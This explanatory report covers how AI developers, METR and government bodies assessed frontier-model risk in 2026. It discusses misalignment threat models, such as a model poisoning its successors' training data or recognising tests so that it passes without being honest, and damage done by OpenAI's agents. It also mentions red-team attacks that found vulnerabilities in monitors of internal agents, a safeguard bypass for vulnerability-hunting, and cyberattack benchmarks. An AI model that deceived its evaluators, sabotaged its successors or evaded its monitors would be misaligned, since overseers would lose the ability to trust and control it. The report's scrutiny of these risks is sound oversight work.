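By August the rating had risen to "low". According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into Anthropic's main codebases, and AI had made the company's research significantly faster, though Anthropic did not believe AI had doubled its pace. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that the company concluded it had not met the threshold but was less confident of this than before.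 METR agreed that the risk was low but was less sure about the threshold.

These two ratings are hard to compare because the evidence changed along with the models. In February, Anthropic based its argument on what the model couldn't do. By August that argument was much weaker, and Anthropic had to rely more on measurements of its own pace, the kind of evidence it had expressed low confidence in six months earlier.

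### What it concluded about misalignment

The February report, which called this threat sabotage, rated the risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic argued that earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals, and that its tests of Claude Opus 4.6 found none that were consistent across situations. The company also argued that the model couldn't undermine those tests and had little ability to reason or carry out long tasks without leaving traces.

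The August report has a more elaborate argument with eight main claims. It divides the risk into misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that would affect a model's behaviour in most situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. For each of these, the calculation has the same form:

expected harm = chance that the misalignment exists × harm it would do × share of the harm that safeguards fail to stop

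Anthropic argued, among other things, that its models probably lack a strong ability to plan and act harmfully without being noticed, and that unknown misalignment across most situations is very unlikely. It acknowledged that many of the other claims would fail if the first were wrong.

thezvi accepts several of the conclusions but disputes the last factor in the formula. If a model were badly misaligned in most situations and nobody had noticed, Anthropic's understanding of its models would already be badly wrong, and its safeguards would be less likely to work. Invented figures show how much this matters. If safeguards normally stop 90% of the harm but would stop only 20% in a case that had escaped every test, the expected harm is eight times as high as the normal figure suggests.

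Thezvi also objects to the list of eight ways in which misalignment might lead to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Anthropic designed its defences with this list in mind, so good results against those eight are weak evidence that the defences would work against ways not on the list. He thinks most of the damage OpenAI's agents did in July fits the list poorly.

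Anthropic attributed the rise in its overall rating to increased uncertainty, but thezvi points out that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is rated "low" in one of the eight claims, and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. In June, Anthropic had already had to correct the summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5, which gave the alignment risk as "low" when it was "very low" in the body. The mistake would have been hard to spot from the evidence alone, because neither phrase corresponds to a stated probability.

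### What it concluded about weapons

The February rating for known chemical and biological weapons was again "very low but not negligible". Anthropic accepted that its best models had extensive knowledge of biology, so the case for this rating depended on safeguards, including its classifiers.

Some of the evidence on the models' abilities was old. Anthropic had decided that a 2.8-fold improvement in its attack-planning trial would require its stronger protections. The highest result it reported was 2.53-fold, and every participant's plan still contained critical errors. But that was with Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic had not repeated the trial with the newer model. Anthropic already applied the stronger protections to both models, so a higher score would not have changed their classification, though it might have changed how effective the safeguards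 needed to be.

Anthropic's classifiers were one of its main safeguards, but they were not running on some contractors' conversations while the company was citing them as protection. After finding the gap, Anthropic revised the February rating from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web. The people who wrote the original rating had full access to the company's systems and still didn't know about the gap.

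Anthropic gave new kinds of weapon the highest of its four February ratings, "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet give much help to a well-resourced team. In May it narrowed the threshold for this threat. A model now crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists. thezvi considers this a reasonable main scenario but worries that Anthropic will overlook other ways a model could help.

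### How other developers compare

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also have frameworks with capability thresholds. In the versions published in 2025, none of them committed to a company-wide risk report on a fixed schedule. They mostly published assessments when they launched new models, so a reader could not learn about everything a company was running six months later.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The framework also applies to agents that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance what AI can do. A group of employees, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership, which makes the decisions.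 A board committee oversees the process. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it must publicly acknowledge doing so.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached a critical capability level. The requirement also covers large-scale internal use of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Internal governance bodies decide whether the case is good enough. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) starts from particular catastrophic outcomes in cybersecurity and in chemical and biological weapons. The test is whether a model would uniquely enable someone to cause them, and senior managers make the decision. A model passes if the attacker could have succeeded with other tools, so the threshold itself depends on marginal risk.

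xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) relies on numbers that are much easier to check. One condition for releasing a model was that it should lie on fewer than half of the questions in a test of honesty called MASK. Anyone with access to the model can repeat the test, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with its automated-research threshold. But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, and a model that recognised the test might pass without being honest. According to thezvi, Elon Musk has said that xAI has no safety department because safety is everyone's responsibility. An arrangement like that leaves it unclear who would write an unwelcome assessment.

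Four of the five companies, including Anthropic, took part in METR's pilot assessment of internally used agents; xAI did not. At all five, the people who decide whether to release a model work for the company that wants to release it.

### From commitments to reports and goals

Anthropic's earlier policies committed it to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. They barred it from training or deploying a model without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 of the policy separated what the company plans to do regardless of others from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic no longer promises to follow the stricter measures if others do not. It also began publishing roadmaps of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and publicly grading its progress toward them.

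Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and co-wrote its pilot risk report, led the work on the new version and defended it in a personal post on LessWrong that month. He had pushed for the change for about a year because he thought some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He was enthusiastic about the reports, the roadmaps and the move towards external review. He pointed out that the policy had always allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted, however, that the company was responsible for the widespread impression that it had bound itself to them.

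Anthropic's experience with the old thresholds gives this defence some support. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it had become increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached its automated-research threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. If a subjective judgement can stop a company's main business, its staff are under great pressure to find that the model is below the threshold. They may find it easier to admit that they don't know when less depends on the answer.

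Critics reply that the promises were valuable because they were inconvenient to keep. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. The original idea was that if a model reached a certain level, the developer would take steps it had specified in advance. If a developer can drop this promise when it becomes hard to keep, its competitors have little reason to trust its next one, and any joint slowdown would need that trust.

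Some conditional commitments remain. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, it must delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors have better protections, it must also delay until it matches them. To apply either commitment, Anthropic would need to know a good deal about other companies' secret work, and the first lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Neither is likely to apply in a close race, when a promise to stop would matter most.

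The critics seem right that the change removed a real constraint, and Karnofsky seems right that the constraint depended on measurements nobody could make well. But Anthropic could have improved its reports by publishing the same evidence and still kept a promise to stop under conditions that are easier to verify, such as a lapse in a required safeguard. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company may still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. In November it paused the general release of new advanced models, though it can also end that pause on its own judgement.

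## Assessment by independent evaluators

Independent evaluators gain nothing when a developer releases a model, so they have less to lose from an unwelcome finding than the developer's own staff do. But they mostly see what the developer agrees to show them, and the developer often has a say in what they publish. How far to trust an independent evaluation therefore depends heavily on the terms of access and publication.

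### Testing, reviewing and investigating

Outside evaluators do three different jobs: testing models, reviewing a developer's argument about risk, and investigating a question from scratch.

Evaluators need to be able to use the model they are testing, preferably with its reasoning visible. For its check of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) had this access for ten business days. Even so, it relied mainly on its knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Evaluators can also test safeguards, which usually means working inside the company. METR's *Updates* records that in March 2026 a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

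A reviewer needs the whole argument, the evidence behind it and answers to questions. METR (2026) had an unredacted copy of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 when it reviewed the report in March, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions. With less access, a reviewer can still find gaps in the reasoning but can't tell what the developer left out. Jurkovic and colleagues had only the internal version of the August risk report when they reviewed its misalignment section, and they describe their review as "relatively lightweight".

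An investigation needs the most access because nobody knows at the start which evidence will matter. Investigators need to examine raw data, interview staff and follow up on unexpected findings. A narrow scope can defeat the purpose, as when the researchers who studied the attack on Hugging Face agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

### Why the February argument failed

METR's review of the February report's section on automated research took nine weeks, from 6 March to 8 May. Anthropic had based its "very low" rating mainly on the survey of 16 employees, and METR found several problems with the survey.

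The survey's most serious flaw was its choice of answers. The key question was whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 40% would have chosen the same answer as someone who thought it was 1%, so even if all 16 people had answered "unlikely", the survey couldn't have shown that the risk was very low.

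The answers were also less unanimous than Anthropic's summary suggested. Five employees at first chose something other than "unlikely". Anthropic contacted them and concluded that they had misunderstood the threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of these conversations. Following up only the answers that implied higher risk can correct mistakes in just one direction. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 "unlikely" and one missing answer. Anthropic also told staff in the survey's title and opening that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the next level of concern, which may have encouraged some of them to say that it had not.

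Even a perfect survey would have left a gap in Anthropic's argument. The company had claimed that the model couldn't fully automate research, but METR pointed out that progress could accelerate enormously before research was fully automated. If AI wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results, the field could move far faster even with people still choosing the research direction. The report also assumed, without giving reasons, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research, such as work on biological weapons.

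METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 was automating a dangerous field. Much of this evidence didn't exist when Anthropic published its rating in February. The conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic had not shown it at the time.

METR's criticisms also led Anthropic to plan revisions to its account of the survey. METR published one review of the original text and another that allowed for the expected changes, and recommended that people read the original. If METR had published only the later version, readers would not have seen the miscounted answer.

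### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

In its next project, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, rather than starting from an argument the company had made. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and the resulting *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November.

METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). METR held about 15 interviews and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The thezvi blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR as calling its access "unprecedented". The access included measurements from different stages of training and forecasts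 for a future model. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor received the chance to try unreleased models itself.

One of the most useful pieces of data was the date on which each model became available to most employees, because it let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. The unreleased models make it much harder to believe that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could support that interpretation.

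Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Their main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gave these results:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
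| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of method, and METR found that most of the alternative methods fitted the data about equally well. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later increase look bigger. The published benchmark evidence is compatible with anything from hardly any acceleration to nearly a tripling, and the team's preference for a figure around two rests partly on information that isn't public.

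METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October. If the causes add up, Anthropic would have been progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, rather than 2 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It was much less sure about the rest, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

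Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Without the details on bottlenecks, readers can't judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. Publishing everything would have let other people try to answer that question, though it would not have settled it, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

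### The verdict on the August report

METR also used this access to review the August report's section on automated research. Anthropic had said publicly that AI was not yet doubling the pace of its research. The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times, and that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low but still considered a figure above two plausible.

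According to Brinsa, METR calculated from the figures it saw that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". If the uncertainty around 1.97 were a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 (an invented figure), the chance that the true value was above two would be about 46%. Anthropic believed its estimate was too high, which would lower this chance, but not enough to justify a confident "not yet".

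METR thought Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. It could still agree that the catastrophic risk was low, because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. METR's work inside the company is consistent with this. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life".

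In May METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument. In November it again accepted the conclusion about risk, but thought the public wording had made a close judgment look clearer than it was. Only someone who had read both versions of the August report could have discovered this.

### What Anthropic could change or block

METR says it does not accept payment for its reviews, evaluations or risk assessments. Developers do give it access and free tokens. In the assessment inside Anthropic, METR used the tokens mostly to analyse data. The other terms changed a good deal during 2026.

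| METR's work, by publication date | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the text | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: review of automated research section | Public report, non-public supplement, answers to questions | Veto and redaction | No redactions; METR had the right to disclose any |
| September: test of Mythos 5.1 | The model, benchmark scores, answers from staff | Review and editing | METR approved the final text |
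| October: review of misalignment section | Internal report only | Veto and redaction | No redactions; minor changes to wording |
| November: assessment inside Anthropic | Internal data and interviews | Redaction of non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed; METR disclosed this |

A veto is worse than a redaction because the public may never learn that it happened. Anthropic reduced this danger in the spring by letting METR say that a review was under way, so people would have asked questions if the review had never appeared. In May, METR said it wanted to move away from vetoes altogether. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article for a Japanese news site, reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's risk analyses under the terms it announced in October.

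The number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. There were none in the engagements where Anthropic held a veto and many in the one with the best access, but METR had far more to redact by then, so the increase doesn't mean that Anthropic became more secretive. The evaluator's right to tell readers about redactions is a more useful measure. In November, METR could say whether a finding depended heavily on redacted material, which let readers discount that finding.

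METR has not always assessed whether redactions were justified. An evaluator needs at least the redacted and unredacted drafts to judge this, and METR received both for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). METR said in its May review that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence. In November, METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it.

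### The October announcement and the White House accord

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic supplies the six-member team with hardware and a workspace, and that the team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results. The company is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

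Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Such a general pledge guarantees little, because a company could meet it either by giving evaluators ten days of access to a model or by having a team of them work in its offices. Anthropic chose something close to the second.

OpenAI's most recent published exercise with METR tested OpenAI's safeguards. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those affecting systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. The findings concern the system as it was on or before 21 July, so they are weak evidence of what the accord has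 changed. In August, Google tried a very different arrangement with the nonprofit AVERI.

### Evidence first, or audits first?

Many proposals for outside evaluators assume that their job is to verify companies' claims. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that verification should not come first, at least for loss of control. (Cotra works at METR but was giving her own views.) An evaluator can verify a claim only if it is precise and there is an accepted way to test it. Companies' claims about loss of control are mostly too vague, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to undermine human control. A model may do well on an alignment benchmark just because its training taught it to do well on such benchmarks.

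Cotra therefore wants evaluators to behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses, finding ways to test them, and publishing as much of the evidence as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain than company employees from moving fast, could help set standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, so a company would find it harder to get away with choosing a lenient one.

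The May review supports Cotra's view. METR could show only that Anthropic's conclusion lacked support when it checked the company's argument. It needed evidence from outside the report to say that the conclusion was nevertheless right. The November assessment also supports her view, because it produced new evidence on a question that Anthropic's public statements had left vague. Cotra concluded from the published part and the text of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic told investors much the same on 10 November. Yet the assessment fell well short of her ideal of transparency, because the strongest evidence was missing.

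AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, wants to make outside scrutiny more like auditing. Investigations designed for one company at a time are hard to compare, and each developer can negotiate what the evaluators examine. For example, midway through METR's work at Anthropic, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. An audit standard that included the check would have made it much harder to drop.

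In January 2026, Miles Brundage and colleagues at AVERI proposed four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. If the level were stated, readers would know how thorough the assessment was, which they can't learn from a rating such as "low".

When AVERI ran a pilot test with Google, the company didn't want to hand over the weights of its Gemini model, and AVERI didn't want Google to see the test questions, since a developer that knows the questions can train on them. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a "double-blind" test in which neither had to share this material with the other. Specialised hardware confirmed which software was running, and only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers. The method still required some trust in Google. It also doesn't ensure that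 the public learns the results. AVERI gave Google a confidential report, and neither published a safety score for Gemini.

Audits seem feasible now for questions with clear answers. An auditor could check whether the bioweapon filters were running on every route into a model, when staff began using it, or whether the company had followed its own policy. A pass mark for loss of control would be premature, and companies might start training their models to meet it. METR's latest proposal is a reasonable step between such audits and a pass mark. It sets out common questions for developers: what their internal incidents show, whether training may be hiding worse problems, whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is accelerating research. If several developers let outsiders answer these questions in the same way, readers could compare the answers before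 anyone agreed on a standard.

### The reasons for secrecy

Developers have decent reasons not to publish everything. Anthropic says that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. It said it also made the November redactions because the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

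On 4 December Anthropic also refused to give the full report to the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade. White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Irish operations, told the committee's chair that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but that the omitted information was too sensitive to share. White called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

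Anthropic's argument is at least consistent, because if faster AI research is dangerous, publishing instructions for speeding it up would add to the danger. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which motive explains a particular redaction. The argument is much weaker as a reason not to show the evidence in confidence to people who don't build AI models. A parliamentary committee could not use the information to train a competing model, though it could leak it. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the assessment at all, but wants Congress to subpoena the full version. A less confrontational option would be for a second evaluator to study the same evidence under the same confidentiality rules and publish its own conclusion, which readers could compare with the first.

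### How independent are the evaluators?

Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR does well on financial independence. It refuses payment from developers, and in August it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. The free tokens are a small benefit compared with that sum.

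Access is the bigger problem. METR lists 15 rounds of model evaluation between March 2023 and September 2026, and 12 of them were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three had no company involvement, and all were of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen. To study an unreleased American model, an evaluator needs an invitation from the company, which can decide not to invite it again. METR notes that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. To its credit, it criticised them anyway, but outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluator has held back other criticisms.

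Evaluators and developers also recruit from the same small group of people. During the work at Anthropic, one member of the METR team discussed a job with the company, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This was sensible, but it can't remove the incentive to please the company for anyone who might want a job there later. More encouragingly, the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, so it is less likely to have gone looking for that result.

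Even a well-funded organisation can struggle to find the expertise it needs. In its May review, METR said that it lacked the knowledge of weapons and cybersecurity needed to examine part of Anthropic's argument closely. This is a good reason for Anthropic to work with SecureBio as well. The assessment of automated research took about 27 person-weeks. Similar assessments of four threat models at each of five developers, done twice a year, would add up to 40 a year and occupy roughly 21 people full time. That is affordable, but few people can do the work, and developers can pay them far more. METR is also a partner of the UK's AI Security Institute and provides technical help to the EU's AI Office, so a mistake in its methods can spread to all the institutions that rely on it.

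An evaluator that holds secrets from several competing companies is also an attractive target for attackers. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that gave METR access to public models and used it to spend a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May others probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a part of the network that METR had accidentally exposed. METR (2026) believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and increased its spending on security. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's model they are studying, and they refer to it by a codename (METR, 2026). Working on Anthropic's hardware may reduce the risk further, because less data has to leave the company, but it also makes METR more dependent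 on Anthropic, which can take the hardware back.

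## Assessment by government testing bodies

A government can pass a law that requires access or order a company to withdraw a model, whereas an independent evaluator loses access if the developer doesn't invite it back. In practice, most government testing of frontier models depends on the developer's agreement.

### What a government can add

Intelligence agencies know things about attackers that outside evaluators can only guess at. An agency that has watched groups plan attacks may know roughly how many such groups there are, what they lacked and why they gave up. If a model finds a software flaw, the agency may also know whether a hostile state was already using it, which greatly affects the marginal risk.

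A government has its own interests in AI, even though it earns nothing when a developer releases a model. The main US testing body is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the body's job as testing models for dangerous capabilities and guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. Security agencies also want to use the models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a presidential memorandum of 5 June directs them to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. The Atomic Energy Commission had similarly mixed roles when it paid for the reassuring 1975 reactor study.

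### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present form in June 2025. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI). It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on what its mandate calls "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The mandate's examples don't include loss of control or automated AI research.

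The Center's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

Under earlier agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not cover every frontier developer and did not provide for publishing the results.

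Most of what the Center publishes is about Chinese models. One report covers GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The Center, then called CAISI, found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to manipulate than other Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), but CAISI added that people who run such a model on their own computers can get around its safeguards anyway.

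The Associated Press reported that the Center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. But NIST's list of publications includes an item on GLM-5.3, a model from mid-August, and guidance on handling incidents during training and testing. In November the Center also released a draft on measuring uplift, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February. However, all the model assessments on the list from 2026 are of Chinese models. The American models are more capable, and the public learns about them from the Center mainly when it uses them as a comparison.

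The Center has also worked on chemical weapons risk through a partnership with the company Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, a benchmark called DualChem that should help agencies judge the risk models pose in chemistry.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Its third section gave several agencies 60 days to design a system for examining models before release. The agencies in charge are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, and CISA, which defends civilian government networks.

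The system starts with a classified benchmark of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The agencies also need a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Keeping the benchmark secret prevents developers from training their models on its questions. However, outsiders can't check whether the threshold is sensible, and the order contains no definition.

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The wording leaves it slightly unclear whether the NSA director sets the threshold, judges a particular model or does both. A developer can ask for a judgement while the model is still in development.

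If the model is covered, its developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together. Thirty days is about twice as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. But the period counts back from a planned release, so the company's staff can use the model before the government receives it. If the order had already existed and Anthropic had given the full 30 days before announcing Mythos Preview, the government would have received the model on 8 March, 12 days after the company's staff did. The period would never begin for a model that the company did not plan to release.

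The section ends by stating that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. A developer can therefore decline to take part, or release a covered model after the government has expressed concern, without breaking the order.

The benchmark also covers only cyber capability. A model that could guide a novice through making a virus, or that secretly worked against its developer, would not become a covered frontier model unless it was also good at hacking. Models with these other dangers may often be good at hacking too, since the most capable models tend to be better at most things. But the NSA's finding that a model is below the threshold would not cover the other threat models.

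### A finished framework that nobody can read

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that, according to a White House official, the agencies had completed the framework by the 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin using it. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

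A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what the public still did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order rules out using that section to create a formal one.

The available evidence of how the government has used its new role comes from officials' remarks and unnamed sources. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director said in August that it wanted access to all AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part. In December, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. It also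 reported that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models", without naming them. If this is right, the voluntary system has more force than its text suggests. Outsiders cannot tell whether those decisions followed the framework or whether the models were dangerous.

### The order to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government can also act against a model under other laws, as it did ten days after Trump signed the order. On 12 June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, according to *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Anthropic had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, it disabled both models for all customers.

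Siddiqui (2026), in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*, reports that the government acted because of a way around the models' safeguards that let users search for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic replied that the flaw was minor and that competitors' models, such as GPT-5.5, had it too. The strength of this argument from marginal risk depends on whether Anthropic's models are much better than GPT-5.5 at finding vulnerabilities. The government's evidence would have helped to settle this, but Anthropic said that the directive came with little documentation.

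Anthropic later released two successors, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. But other developers could see that the government was able to shut down a commercial model within a day. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such action affects companies' compliance with the order. A company deciding whether to join a voluntary review may well conclude that refusing is risky.

### The UK AI Security Institute

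The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to demand a model, so it needs developers' cooperation to get access to unreleased models. Its budget has been much larger than the US Center's, at roughly $80 million a year if the Associated Press comparison is right, and it publishes much more about American models than the Center does. It has measured the cyber capabilities of frontier models since 2023, so its results are useful for tracking how those capabilities change.

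AISI's standard method combines short tasks with long simulations. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a set of 95 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, testing skills such as cryptography and reverse engineering. AISI then has models attempt simulated attacks on whole networks, because an attacker has to combine these skills. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of these simulations, after Mythos Preview. AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one company's models.

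UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

This gap limits how much a government can achieve by reviewing closed models. Suppose the NSA finds a dangerous hacking ability 30 days before an American company releases a model. At the current gap, defenders then have about five to eight months before anyone can download a model with similar skills. They can use that time to repair software, and the executive order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repairs. But restricting the American model indefinitely would not keep the ability from attackers for much longer, unless someone also slowed the open-weight developers.

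### The joint test of Kimi K3

AISI and the US Center jointly tested one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, had released it on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model's release.

One test, ExploitBench, presents 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web programs inside Google's Chrome browser. The model must turn each one into a working attack, and the most serious result is being able to run any code on the target. The other test is the 32-step attack, which AISI had used on earlier models, on a simulated company with about 20 computers. The attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

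| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities that led to running any code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the simulated attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

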